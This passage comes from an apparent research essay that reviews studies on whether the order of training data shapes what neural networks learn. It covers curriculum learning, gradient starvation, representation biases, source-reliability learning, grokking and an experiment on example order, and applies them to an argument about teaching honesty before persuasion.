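The idea of training a network on easy examples before hard ones goes back at least to the 1990s, and Bengio, Louradour, Collobert and Weston made it well known in *Curriculum Learning* (2009). In some later experiments a curriculum helped, but in others starting with the hardest examples worked just as well.

Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020), in *When Do Curricula Work?*, tried to settle the question by training over 25,000 image classifiers. They scored each image's difficulty by how reliably other networks classified it when they had not trained on it. Training began with part of the dataset and added the rest according to one of 180 schedules. They ran every schedule with the easiest images first, with the hardest first, and in random order. The random order served as a control, because growing the dataset during training could help regardless of order.

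Under normal conditions, none of the 540 combinations was significantly better than ordinary training. Many seemed better than the average ordinary run, but the advantage disappeared when the researchers gave ordinary training the same number of attempts and picked the best. On one dataset, the random sequence produced the best average accuracy. Easy-first training helped when training was limited to a tenth or less of the usual number of steps, and when 20% to 80% of the images had wrong labels. In the second case, some of the best schedules never reached the mislabelled images, so the gain came from leaving out bad data.

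A smaller experiment in the same study matters more for the first premise because it measured the learned order directly. Training on easy images first left that order largely unchanged, since networks learn easy images first anyway. Training on hard images first led the networks to learn them earlier. But this intervention was drastic, because the networks trained only on the hardest fifth of the images for the first 80% of training.

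*An Analytical Theory of Curriculum Learning in Teacher-Student Networks* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically for a simple network that sees each example once, as language models mostly do in pretraining. In this setting, a curriculum speeds up learning but barely changes final performance. It helps most when the relevant signal is small compared with the irrelevant variation. The theory may also explain some of the conflicting results, because in a considerable range of settings both easy-first and hard-first training do better than a random order.

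### Curricula for language models

Pretraining resembles the conditions in which curricula helped image classifiers, because the data are noisy and most models train on them only about once. *Beyond Random Sampling* describes over 200 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, trained on documents ordered by one of six measures of difficulty, such as the variety of vocabulary or how much the text can be compressed. When a curriculum helped, the model matched the best score of a model trained on randomly ordered documents in 18% to 45% fewer steps.

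Sorting training text from easy to hard gave models a mostly temporary lead. In an experiment that sorted 10 billion tokens strictly by difficulty, five of the six curricula were ahead of random training for about the first 4 billion tokens, after which the gap narrowed. By the end, the scores had converged or were slightly higher with the curriculum. The sixth, based on a standard readability formula, started out behind. This experiment trained only one model per curriculum, so final differences of 1% or 2% could easily be due to the random seed. But models given a curriculum only as a warm-up, followed by randomly ordered text, kept an advantage of up to 3.5%, which suggests that an early order can affect later ability, at least at this scale.

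*Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* followed models for longer, over 300 billion tokens of training. Elgaar and Amiri split a large text collection into pieces of 2,048 tokens and used the same pieces in every run. They sorted the pieces by the age at which people typically learn the words, by word frequency, or by the variety of verbs, and compared each order with a random one. They trained models with 14 million to 410 million parameters on all four orders, but trained 1-billion-parameter models only on the random and verb-variety orders.

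To find out whether a curriculum leads a network through different stages, the researchers calculated 14 statistics of the weights at each checkpoint and fitted a model that assigned each checkpoint to one of five phases. The 14-million-parameter networks went through the same phases under every order, but the curricula changed how long some phases lasted. Sorting by frequency lengthened the second phase, while the other two curricula lengthened the third. This is good evidence that the broad course of training is hard to alter. However, the phases describe properties of the weights, such as their overall size, so two networks could pass through the same five phases and still learn particular concepts in a different order.

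The effect on ability was uneven. The table shows final accuracy on two grammatical tests, alongside results for the random order. The first test covers questions such as "What did she buy?", where the object has moved to the front, and the second covers phrases like "at most three".

| Parameters | Moved objects: verb variety | Moved objects: random | Quantity phrases: frequency | Quantity phrases: random |
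|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 54.6% | 42.4% | 35.5% | 61.9% |
| 31 million | 74.2% | 55.5% | 62.6% | 63.1% |
| 70 million | 77.5% | 63.9% | 43.8% | 75.5% |
| 160 million | 76.2% | 75.0% | 80.5% | 95.3% |
| 410 million | 82.2% | 83.7% | 89.1% | 85.6% |

Both the benefit of one curriculum and the harm of the other disappeared at 410 million parameters. Measures of stability followed the same trend. Late in training, the output layers of the smallest models deteriorated under the random order but not under the curricula, while at 410 million parameters the results hardly differed. Elgaar and Amiri think that curricula mainly help networks that are close to the limit of their capacity. However, a gap remained on a test of how words like "ever" depend on "only", where the largest model in the table scored 64.0% with the frequency curriculum and 78.7% with the random order. The individual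 figures are noisy, so this gap may be due to chance, but it is too early to conclude that order has no effect on large models.

When the 31-million-parameter model was trained with the curriculum reversed, from high to low verb variety, it lost much of the gain. The direction mattered for that model, but it isn't clear whether this was due to the documents' difficulty or their subject matter, because sorting by these measures also sorts by source. The frequency curriculum, for example, puts much of the computer code early and general web pages late. Telling the two explanations apart would require an experiment that sorted the documents within each source.

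### How a falling learning rate weakens a curriculum

Curricula often save the best text for the end of training, when developers also lower the learning rate, so each of the best documents can change the weights only a little. *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is why earlier studies found such limited gains from curricula. Luo and colleagues tested the explanation on models with 1.5 billion parameters and recommend designing the data order and the learning-rate schedule together.

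Two later studies support them. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes four runs that tested two learning rate schedules, each with and without extra curated text in the last 10% of training. Curated text gave the best result when the learning rate stayed constant until that point and then fell quickly. When the rate fell gradually throughout training, the same text made the model slightly worse. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* varied when the learning rate started to fall. In all 19 comparisons, the best results came from keeping the rate high when the specialized text arrived and lowering it only during the last 10% to 40% of the remaining steps.

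Developers can also find a good position for important data by running the finished model over its training data, in the original order, and seeing where its loss is lowest. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* proposes placing the best data there. If the learning rate falls in steps, this low point can come well before the end of training. Developers can predict the shape of the loss curve from the optimizer's settings, so they don't need a complete trial run.

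These methods control how much a text influences the final model. A developer could use them to give honesty texts more weight, but that would not show that the model learned honesty before or after anything else.

### A task where order provably helps

For some tasks, the right order makes an enormous difference. The standard example is parity. Each input is a string of 100 bits, and the answer is whether the number of ones among five particular bits is odd or even. The network has to learn which five.

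Suppose every bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Knowing one bit doesn't help predict the answer, and neither does knowing four of the five relevant bits, because the fifth is equally likely to produce either answer. In the terms of the linear theory, every partial pattern has a strength of zero. Gradient descent works by improving on partial success, so it gets almost no signal about which of the 75,287,520 possible sets of five bits is the right one.

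Suppose the strings are sparse, with each bit being 1 only a tenth of the time. For any relevant bit, the other four relevant bits then contain an even number of ones with probability (1 + 0.8⁴)/2, or about 0.70. The answer is "odd" about 70% of the time if that bit is 1 and about 30% of the time if it is 0. For an irrelevant bit, the figure is 34% in both cases. The network can use this difference to find the relevant bits one at a time among 100 candidates. It can then train on balanced strings to learn the cases with many ones, which are rare in the sparse data. If the sparse strings are only a small part of a shuffled dataset, the balanced ones obscure this difference, so training on the sparse strings first helps. *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities* (Cornacchia and Mossel, 2023) analyses curricula of this kind.

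Unlike parity, ordinary text contains partial patterns that are informative. Word frequency predicts the next word poorly but better than a random guess, word pairs predict it better, and triples better still. Michaelov and colleagues observed networks improving through these steps without a curriculum. A curriculum for text can therefore save time, but it rarely has to supply a signal that would otherwise be missing. Some skills may be more like parity, such as long calculations in which one wrong step ruins the answer. Concepts like honesty probably are not, since stories, news reports and arguments contain many partial clues to who is lying.

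### How far developers can change the learned order

Developers can clearly change when a model learns something, but the first premise requires them to change the order of learning, and a curriculum that speeds everything up leaves the order as it was. The hard-first experiment on images shows that the order can change, but only after the developers withheld most of the data for most of training. There is less evidence for language models, because the curriculum studies measured overall ability, grammar or statistics of the weights, and none recorded the order in which a model learned particular concepts under different data orders.

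How freely a developer can choose the order probably depends on how the two concepts are related. If one is a component of the other, as with the combined tasks, reversing them will usually be difficult. Neither honesty nor persuasion is a component of the other, so these results don't rule out teaching either one first, though this is difficult because web text is full of both.

Adding texts about honesty at the start would strengthen that pattern, so the model would learn it sooner. In the linear network, raising a pattern's strength from 1 to 3 cuts its learning time from 4.6τ to 1.9τ. But if persuasion is even stronger in the same text, the model will still learn persuasion first. To be sure of the order, the developer would also have to filter persuasion out of the early data. That is much harder than moving a block of documents, and it would leave the model with less varied text.

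## How an earlier concept shapes the representation of a later one

According to the second premise of the argument, if a developer does manage to teach a model about honesty before persuasion, the model will represent persuasion differently than if it had learned about persuasion first. The model could reuse features it already has for honesty to build its concept of persuasion. Honesty could also crowd out persuasion by predicting the right answers so well that too little error is left for the model to learn about persuasion. Or the model could learn both concepts fully but give the earlier one an unequal share of its internal activity.

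### Reuse

The two-layer network from the previous section shows why an existing feature speeds up later learning. The network learns slowly at first because the weights *u* and *v* both start near zero. But if an earlier task has already raised *u* to 1, *v* starts growing at once. The network then learns half of a pattern of strength 1 within 0.7τ, compared with 2.3τ from scratch. Gradient descent therefore tends to connect a new task to existing features before it can build others.

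In that network, the result is the same either way, and only the speed differs. Reuse changes the result only if the new task could be solved with different features. For example, a model that already has a feature for "pleases the reader" might use it to recognize persuasive writing, while another model might learn to recognize the structure of an argument.

Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, looked for signs of reuse in two small models from the open Pythia family, with 160 million and 410 million parameters. At seven checkpoints, they trained sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break a model's activity into many features, only a few active at once. They then matched features that responded to the same text at successive checkpoints. About 50 features in each model persisted through most of training. Of these, 73% in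 the smaller model and 59% in the larger one were present after the first 1,000 of 143,000 steps. By the end, 64% and 53% of all active features were linked to this early group, directly or through other features. Features counted as linked if they responded to overlapping sets of tokens.

Removing the persistent features raised the smaller model's loss by 0.90, while removing a similar number of comparably broad features that had not persisted raised it by 0.57. The uncertainty ranges overlap, but the difference was clearer in the larger model (0.52 and 0.14). These early features therefore seem to matter to the finished model. But a later feature that responds to some of the same tokens as an earlier one may not be built from it. The researchers also did not change the order of learning, so other features might have played the same role if they had come first. Much of the effect came from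 features that mark the boundaries between characters, which are very different from a concept like honesty.

The inputs these features responded to stabilized early, but the features' effect on the model's predictions kept changing. Stecher and colleagues found that restoring the features' early directions in the model's activity raised the loss about as much as removing the features.

*Lost but not erased* (2026) describes speech models whose training language suddenly changed. Traces of the first language persisted mainly at the lowest levels of representation, and the researchers suggest that later learning adapts low-level features but more readily overwrites higher-level ones. If language models behave similarly, a higher-level concept learned early, such as honesty, would be among the more easily overwritten.

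Knowing that one kind of training helps another also isn't enough to decide which order to use. *A helps B while B hurts A* (2026) measured how much different sources of instruction-tuning data helped or hurt accuracy on a target task, and predicted that models would do better if the more helpful source came last. The prediction held for only one of five pairs of sources when both orders used identical examples. With three seeds per order, the experiment could have missed differences smaller than about two percentage points.

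### Crowding out

Suppose a network has to classify statements as honest or deceptive. In its training data, two features both predict the label perfectly: the tone of the statement and whether it agrees with the facts. The network gives tone a weight of *w*₁ and factual agreement a weight of *w*₂. Both features always point to the right answer, so the total evidence for the right answer is *m* = *w*₁ + *w*₂. With logistic loss, the usual choice for a task with two possible labels, the network gives the right answer a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−*m*)), and the loss is

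*L* = ln(1 + e^(−*m*)).

The slope of the loss with respect to *w*₂ is −1/(1 + e^*m*), so gradient descent raises *w*₂ at a rate proportional to 1/(1 + e^*m*), the probability the network still gives to the wrong answer. Once tone alone makes the network confident, this probability is close to zero, and the network learns very little more from the facts.

| Weight of tone (*w*₁), with *w*₂ = 0 | Probability of the right answer | Learning signal for the facts |
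|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.27 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.12 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.018 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.0025 |

Now suppose the network first trains on statements in which only tone is informative, until *w*₁ reaches 4. If each weight grows by 1/(1 + e^*m*) per unit of time, this takes about 58 units. The network then trains for another 58 units on statements in which both features are informative, and ends with *w*₁ = 4.56 and *w*₂ = 0.56. For a false statement in an honest tone, the evidence for "honest" is then 4.56 − 0.56 = 4, so the network gives the statement a 98% probability of being honest. A network that learned about the facts first would give the same statement a 98% probability of being deceptive. One that had both features from the start would have equal weights and give each label a probability of 50%.

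This order effect lasts as long as the same training continues, because both weights always receive the same update and the difference between them stays at 4. But order hasn't fixed the result, because different training can remove the difference. If the developer switches to statements in which tone is misleading and only the facts give the right answer, the network is confidently wrong, so it receives a strong learning signal and the difference disappears in about 2.5 units of time. A penalty on large weights would also remove it, but more slowly. The strong learning signal may help explain why a few conflicting examples had such a large effect on Baines and colleagues' ship-dispatching model.

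Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) named this effect gradient starvation in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*. They analysed a network with one hidden layer, trained to distinguish two classes. Every example in one class has a first feature, and only some have a second. Neither feature occurs in the other class, so either is enough to identify the class. If a tenth of the examples in the first class have the second feature, then by the time the network is 99.99% confident about examples with only the first feature, it can be at most 72% confident about an example with only the second.

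Another test used photographs of cats and dogs, with the dogs made brighter and the cats darker. A network trained on these pictures classified new pictures with the same alteration perfectly, but got only 43.2% of unaltered ones right. The animals' whiskers and outlines were still visible in the training pictures, but once the network had learned to use brightness, there was almost no error left from which to learn about them.

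*Gradient Starvation* (2020) formally defines one feature as starving another if strengthening the first reduces the network's response to the second at the end of training. It proves that this happens in a simplified network when two features of unequal strength interact. In one experiment, the researchers moved two groups of points slightly apart, so that a straight line could separate them. The network then used only one of the two coordinates. Longer training, a penalty on large weights and a different optimizer did not help, but penalizing large outputs helped because it stopped the dominant feature from growing so strong.

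The theorem is about the strength of features, though, not the order in which the network learns them. The simplified network has a penalty on large weights and only one best solution, so training would eventually reach that solution whichever feature the network learned first. For order to matter, training has to stop before that point, or something else has to keep the network from moving between solutions.

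Transformers have an additional obstacle. Their attention weights determine how much the model draws on each token, and the weights add up to 1. *Syntax vs. Semantics* (Zhao and Du, 2026) shows that the learning signal, or gradient, for attending to a token is proportional to the weight the token already has. If the model attends to an equals sign whose attention score is 5 points higher than the relevant variable's, the variable has a weight of about e^(−5), or 0.7%, and its gradient is also small. In a small transformer trained on simple code, the gradients for variable names stayed small while the model learned surface patterns. They then rose sharply, and the model learned which variables it had to look up.

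In that case the early pattern delayed the later one but did not prevent it, presumably because a variable's value can't be predicted from punctuation. An earlier concept can keep crowding out a later one only if the earlier concept leaves hardly any error on the training data. That seems unlikely for honesty and persuasion in pretraining, because a large body of text contains many passages that only one of the two concepts helps to predict. It is more plausible when a developer fine-tunes a model on a few thousand examples that fit both concepts equally well.

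### An unequal share of the representation

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, studied how strongly a network represents two features once it has learned both perfectly. They used a multilayer perceptron, a network in which each layer connects fully to the next, with four hidden layers. Its input was a string of zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of one digit, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other digits was odd or even. The remaining digits were noise. The two features were statistically independent and had separate outputs, so mastering one did not reduce the error on the other.

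The researchers trained the network until it got both features right on new inputs. They then measured each feature's share of the variance in the last hidden layer, meaning the fraction explained by a regression that predicts the layer's activity from the feature's value. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up article, reports a share of over 50% for the easy feature and only about 5% for the hard one. The network learned the easy feature almost immediately, but that feature's share kept growing long afterwards, especially while the network was learning the hard one.

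To test whether the easy feature dominated because the network learned it first, Lampinen and colleagues reversed the order. They trained networks on the hard feature alone until the networks had mastered it, then added the easy one. The hard feature had the larger share at first, but the easy feature soon overtook it and ended up ahead by a somewhat smaller margin than before. So learning order is one of several causes of the gap. Order may not explain all of the narrowing either, because the networks trained on the hard feature in both phases and on the easy one only in the second.

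Another cause is that a network can compute a hard feature in more than one way. To tell whether exactly one of two inputs is on, it can check that at least one is on and that they aren't both on, or it can detect "only the first" and "only the second" separately. Both methods give the same answer but use different intermediate features, so a regression on the answer alone misses some of this activity. The researchers also counted activity related to any combination of the hard feature's inputs. With this measure, the gap disappeared, and sometimes slightly reversed, in networks that had learned the hard feature first. A large gap remained in networks trained on both features together.

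The share also depended on how common a feature was. Features present in 10% of the examples had smaller shares than equally difficult features present in 50%. Other kinds of network showed similar biases, with one exception.

| Network | What it learned to report | What had the larger share |
|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | One input; whether four others add up to an odd number | The single input |
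| Transformer | Patterns in strings of letters | Near the output, simpler patterns and those it reported earlier in its answer |
| Convolutional network | Colour, texture and shape of an object | Colour, the easiest feature |
| ResNet | The same three properties | Shape, the slowest to learn |

The ResNet learned colour first, so here the feature learned later had the larger share. When the researchers added other objects to the images and asked for simpler classifications, the ResNet favoured colour and texture instead. In multilayer perceptrons, randomly switching off units during training could also reverse the bias with some optimizers, though only at the very end of training.

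Lampinen and colleagues also trained transformers on one feature after another. In the part of the network that reads the input, the ranking hardly changed after the first few features. Near the output, training order had a weaker effect than in the perceptrons. These were small networks trained on artificial tasks, so the size of the effect in a large language model could be quite different.

### When a larger share affects behaviour

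A feature can account for a small share of the variance in a representation and still completely determine the output that depends on it. Suppose one unit has an activity of 3 or −3 depending on the first feature, and another has an activity of 1 or −1 depending on the second. The first feature then accounts for 90% of the variance. But if the next layer's weight on the second unit is three times as large, the two features have equal influence.

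Lampinen and colleagues confirmed that both features had a causal role in one of their perceptrons. Steering the network along either feature's direction reversed its answers for that feature without affecting its answers for the other. The hard feature needed a smaller shift because it accounted for less of the variance.

A large share can therefore mislead researchers who study a model's internal activity. In the follow-up, a network that computed both features looked very similar to one that computed only the easy feature, and very different from one that computed only the hard feature. The authors also discuss an extreme case, homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate correctly with encrypted numbers without decrypting them, even though the activity looks nothing like the quantities involved.

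Even a well-preserved representation may have little effect on what a model writes. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) pretrained transformers on an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of its rules. The models soon produced almost no text that used the other rules. But their representations of those rules stayed almost unchanged for orders of magnitude more training steps, and they could still interpret the rules in a prompt.

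A larger share of the representation can matter when a network has to learn something new. Lampinen and colleagues trained classifiers on the representations of their finished perceptrons, using a new label that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. When both were strong predictors, the classifiers relied mainly on the easy one. In the example of two units with activities of 3 and 1, gradient descent changes the first unit's weight three times as fast, and a given change in that weight has three times the effect on the output, so the first feature's contribution grows nine times as fast. This reduces the error that would otherwise drive learning of the second feature, so the first crowds out the second. The classifier experiment compared an easy feature with a hard one, so it doesn't show that an early feature would have the same advantage over a later one of equal difficulty.

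In *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) connected early representations with later behaviour in small language models. They trained transformers with about 2 million parameters on facts about people's births and deaths, written in two artificial languages. Most facts appeared in only one language. All the models recalled facts almost perfectly in the language they had learned them in, but their accuracy in the other language ranged from 40% to 100%.

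The difference appeared early in training. Models that began to group sentences by language transferred facts poorly, while those that represented the same fact similarly in both languages transferred them well. Across training runs, a score for this similarity correlated at 0.97 with accuracy in the other language. When Blum and colleagues changed the data so that each city appeared equally often in both languages, the language was less predictive of the answer, and more facts transferred. Making the languages harder to tell apart also improved transfer. The models kept representing the difference between the languages after they had learned the facts and no longer needed it.

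This is close to what the second premise requires, because the models learned to group data by language early and also failed to generalize in a way that ordinary tests in one language would have missed. But the researchers changed the content and form of the data, not its order. Those changes could have affected transfer in some other way, and the early grouping could have been a symptom rather than the cause.

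To test learning order directly, researchers would need two models that had learned the same two concepts equally well but in opposite orders. They would measure each concept's share, fine-tune both models on examples that either concept could explain, and see which concept each model followed when the two conflicted. They could then enlarge one concept's activity in a single model and reduce the weights that read it by the same factor, which would initially leave the model's behavior unchanged. If fine-tuning on the same examples then produced a different result, the concept's share would be the cause.

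### Earlier lessons about reliability

Earlier training can also change how much a model learns from later text. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues showed this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023) by fine-tuning a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model in two stages.

The first stage of the experiment replaced the names of famous people with meaningless strings. The model trained on questions and answers about these people, along with definitions saying whom each string stood for. Every definition contained one of two random tags. Definitions with the first, reliable tag always agreed with the answers, and definitions with the second never did. In the second stage, the model trained only on definitions of new strings. These were all correct, but some had the reliable tag and some the unreliable one. Afterwards, the model answered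 questions about the new strings better if their definitions had the reliable tag. Nothing in the second stage rewarded treating the tags differently, and the training loss was practically the same for both kinds of definition.

The difference was small but consistent across 20 seeds. It first became noticeable in models with 1 billion parameters and was larger in bigger ones. It also appeared in Llama 2, in small models trained from scratch and in an image classifier.

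One possible explanation is that the first stage changed the direction of later updates. The researchers compared the gradient for each new definition with the gradients for the correct answers to questions about it, before the model had trained on either. These gradients were more closely aligned when the definition had the reliable tag, so learning the definition also moved the model towards the right answers. The researchers could not establish what causes this alignment. Larger batches weakened the effect, as one theory predicts, but they also made the model worse at the task overall.

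The same could happen with texts about values. A model that has learned that companies' codes of conduct rarely match what their employees do might learn little from a document describing how it should behave. That goes well beyond the experiment, which used artificial data and tested factual questions. A simple account of trust also doesn't explain why, in one test, the model did better on definitions with a new tag than on those with the reliable tag.

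The two-stage design makes the influence of the earlier lesson easy to see, but the effect was just as strong when Krasheninnikov and colleagues combined the material from both stages and trained on it together. The model may still have learned which tag was reliable before it learned most of the new definitions, without the developer having to arrange the data in that order.

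## When later learning replaces earlier structure: grokking and developmental stages

Some of the structure a network builds early is lost later in the same training run, even though the data and objective stay the same. The clearest case is grokking, a delayed jump from memorizing the training examples to solving unseen ones. Such cases conflict with the argument's third premise, that early structure survives later training.

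### How a network replaces its memorized answers

Researchers usually study grokking with modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues used a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 50 gives 150 − 113 = 37. They trained a small transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon answered all its training pairs correctly but did badly on the rest. It took about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data, to get nearly all the other pairs right too.

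The researchers then worked out how the finished network adds. It places each number on a circle, at an angle of 2π*k*/113 times the number, where *k* is a whole number called the frequency. Turning by the first number's angle and then by the second's gives the angle of the sum. For each possible answer *c* to *a* + *b*, the network computes

cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113),

which is 1 if *c* is correct and less than 1 otherwise. A single frequency may separate neighbouring answers poorly. With *k* = 1, the wrong answer 38 would score 0.998 in the example above. The network therefore adds up the results for five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five counted equally, 37 would score 5 and 38 would score about −2. When the researchers removed these frequencies from the network's output, its accuracy fell to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved its performance.

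Knowing the algorithm, they could look for it at earlier checkpoints. They deleted the five frequencies to see how much the network relied on memorized answers for its training pairs, and kept only those frequencies to see how well the trigonometric circuit worked by itself. These two tests showed that training had three phases.

| Phase | Epochs | Inside the network | Performance on new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
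| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | The network stores the training answers and makes no use of the five frequencies | Poor |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | The trigonometric circuit gradually takes over the training pairs | Still poor |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | The memorized answers disappear | Suddenly becomes nearly perfect |

The trigonometric circuit was therefore in place well before the network could use it reliably on new pairs. The sudden improvement came when training removed the older solution.

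### Why the later solution wins

Both solutions answer the training pairs correctly, so something other than accuracy has to favour the trigonometric one. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, argue that it is weight decay, the penalty on large weights that developers commonly add to the loss:

total loss = prediction loss + (*α*/2) · ‖θ‖²,

where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights and *α* sets the strength of the penalty. Once a network gets every training example right, it can still lower the prediction loss by becoming more confident, which usually takes larger weights. The penalty pushes the weights back down. A circuit is more efficient than another if it produces the same confidence with smaller weights, and gradient descent can lower the total loss by strengthening the efficient circuit and weakening the other.

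Memorization becomes less efficient as the dataset grows, because a memorizing circuit has to store every new example and so needs larger weights. The trigonometric circuit already gives the right answer for new examples, so it doesn't have to change. Suppose, with invented figures, that the penalty for each unit of confidence is 1.5 for the trigonometric circuit and 1 per thousand training examples for the memorizing circuit. With 500 examples, memorizing has the lower penalty (0.5 against 1.5). With 3,800 examples, about as many as Nanda and colleagues used, it has a much higher one (3.8 against 1.5). The penalties are equal at 1,500 examples, which is the critical dataset size in this illustration.

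Whether the less efficient circuit disappears altogether depends on how the penalty grows with the confidence a circuit supplies. If the penalty grows in proportion to that confidence, it is lowest when the model uses only the more efficient circuit. If it grows with the square of that confidence, it is lowest when the model uses both, and with 3,800 examples the memorizing circuit would still supply 28% of the confidence. Varma and colleagues found that both outcomes are possible in a simplified model, so an early solution can remain even when a more efficient one supplies most of the confidence.

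The trigonometric circuit prevails because it is more efficient, but it comes second because the network learns it more slowly. In the simplified model, each circuit's strength is the product of two weights, so a circuit that starts with smaller weights grows more slowly, as in Saxe and colleagues' two-layer network. When the model learned both circuits at the same speed, it generalized from the start. When the slower circuit was also the less efficient one, it never grew.

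The researchers also tested a prediction of the theory. If a network that has already grokked continues training on fewer examples than the critical size, memorization becomes the more efficient solution again, so the network should stop generalizing even though it sees no new or misleading examples. In the experiments, networks that had reached 100% accuracy on the full set of pairs fell to nearly zero on unseen pairs after enough further training on a small subset. The drop was sharp around a particular subset size, and the strength of the weight decay made almost no difference to the final accuracy. The researchers call this loss of generalization "ungrokking".

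In grokking, the general solution replaces the memorized one, and in ungrokking, the reverse happens. The final solution depends on which circuit is more efficient for the current data, and the circuit learned first has no lasting advantage. This is close to the minimum path dependence that Hebbar and Hubinger described.

But reaching the final solution can take a very long time. The number of epochs needed for grokking grows faster than exponentially as the dataset shrinks. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 examples, somewhat above their estimate of the critical size. At least six ended with accuracy that had clearly improved but was far from perfect, 83% in one case. Many others stayed at intermediate accuracy for millions of epochs before they generalized fully. If a developer trains for only a fraction of that time, the model may keep an early solution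 that further training would have replaced.

The researchers acknowledge that their theory is incomplete, because other experiments have produced grokking without weight decay. They suggest that gradient descent itself may also tend toward efficient circuits. Modular addition has only two types of solution, an inefficient one that is learned quickly and an efficient one that is learned slowly. Language models, by contrast, need many circuits working together to predict text. These circuits probably vary widely in efficiency and in how quickly they are learned, so there may be no single moment when one solution replaces another.

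Traces of early training can survive grokking. Networks trained from different starting weights may use different frequencies for the same algorithm, and Varma and colleagues suspect that the starting weights determine which ones. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains how these frequencies emerge by a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which parts of a network succeed because they happened to start out well. But two networks that both add perfectly give the same answers, whichever frequencies they use.

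### An experiment with the order of the examples

The order of the training data can also determine which frequencies a network uses, and in one experiment it determined whether the network generalized at all. In *The Order Is The Message*, LeDoux (2026) trained a two-layer transformer on addition modulo 9,973, using 300,000 (0.3%) of the about 99.5 million possible pairs. LeDoux presented these pairs in four different orders, starting each time from the same weights.

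In the main structured order, LeDoux divided the first number of each pair by 99 and sorted the pairs by the remainder, then by the number itself. The sequence began with pairs whose first number was 0, then 99, 198, 297 and so on to the end of the range, followed by 1, 100, 199 and so on. Each first number appeared in about 30 pairs, so a batch of 256 pairs covered eight or nine numbers spaced 99 apart. Every epoch used the same sequence.

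| Order | Accuracy on new pairs | Epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Sorted by remainder, same order every epoch | 99.5% | 487 |
| Shuffled once, same order every epoch | 99.5% | 659 |
| Shuffled again for every epoch | 0.30% | 5,000 |
| Sorted by the correct answer, same order every epoch | 0.01% | 5,000 |

Guessing would give 0.01% accuracy. The network whose training pairs were reshuffled every epoch memorized all of them, while the network whose pairs were sorted by answer failed to learn even its training pairs.

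LeDoux explains the difference by the way one update changes the next. Suppose the network trains on batch A and then on batch B, with a step size of η. To a first approximation, the step on A changes the gradient for B from ∇L_B to

∇L_B − η H_B ∇L_A,

where H_B, the Hessian, describes how B's gradient changes as the weights move. If the network instead sees B before A, the roles are reversed. The two orders therefore leave the weights apart by about η²(H_B ∇L_A − H_A ∇L_B). In the earlier example with one weight that moves halfway to each number, this formula gives exactly the gap of 0.25 between the orders (0, 1) and (1, 0). If the data are shuffled differently every epoch, these small differences point in changing directions and largely cancel out. If the order stays the same, they can add up.

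The network's internal activity suggests that it learned something from the order of the data. When the data were sorted by remainder, the strongest frequency in the network's representation of the numbers was 101, which is 9,973 divided by 99, rounded. The spacing of 99 came from the sequence, not from any single example. The same frequency was strongest in all six runs with this order, despite different starting weights and training pairs. Five of those runs generalized fully, and one got stuck at 20% to 25% accuracy. All six runs with a single fixed shuffle generalized.

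This is strong evidence that order can matter a great deal for one task, but modular addition is unusually favourable to this effect. The solution is made of regular waves, and practically any fixed order of numbers on a clock contains some that the network can use. LeDoux acknowledges that a fixed order might not help where the solution has no such connection to the sequence. Honesty may be such a case, since it has no obvious counterpart to the spacing of 99.

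The size of the effect also depended on how much data the network had. On a 97-hour clock, with 26.5% of the pairs available for training, the network generalized under every order LeDoux tested in repeated runs. With the stronger weight decay, both fixed orders took 230 epochs on average, compared with 253 for fresh shuffling. With weight decay one-tenth as strong, sorting took 1,375 epochs, a fixed shuffle 1,206 and fresh shuffling 1,776.

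The design also leaves other explanations open. A fixed order keeps the same examples together in each batch, while a fresh shuffle regroups them, so order was not quite the only difference. LeDoux ran the main experiment with fresh shuffling on only one seed, and that network might have generalized if training had continued. Most importantly, the successful networks saw the same sequence hundreds of times. Language models see most of their pretraining text about once, so small differences cannot build up over repeated passes. LeDoux also never gave the networks the same further training afterwards, so the experiment does not show whether the order effect lasts.

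### Finding stages from the shape of the loss

Nanda and colleagues could follow the trigonometric circuit because they already knew what the finished network computed. Nobody has such a complete description of a large language model, so researchers in developmental interpretability look for signs that a network's structure is changing even when they don't know in advance what will form. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, treats developmental interpretability as one of the field's six main approaches.

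Much of this work uses singular learning theory, a branch of statistics developed by Sumio Watanabe. It starts from the fact that many changes to a neural network's weights have little or no effect on the loss. The local learning coefficient, λ, measures how restricted the weights are near a solution. As ε gets smaller, the volume of the set of nearby weights whose loss is at most ε higher than the solution's shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, apart from a logarithmic factor in some cases.

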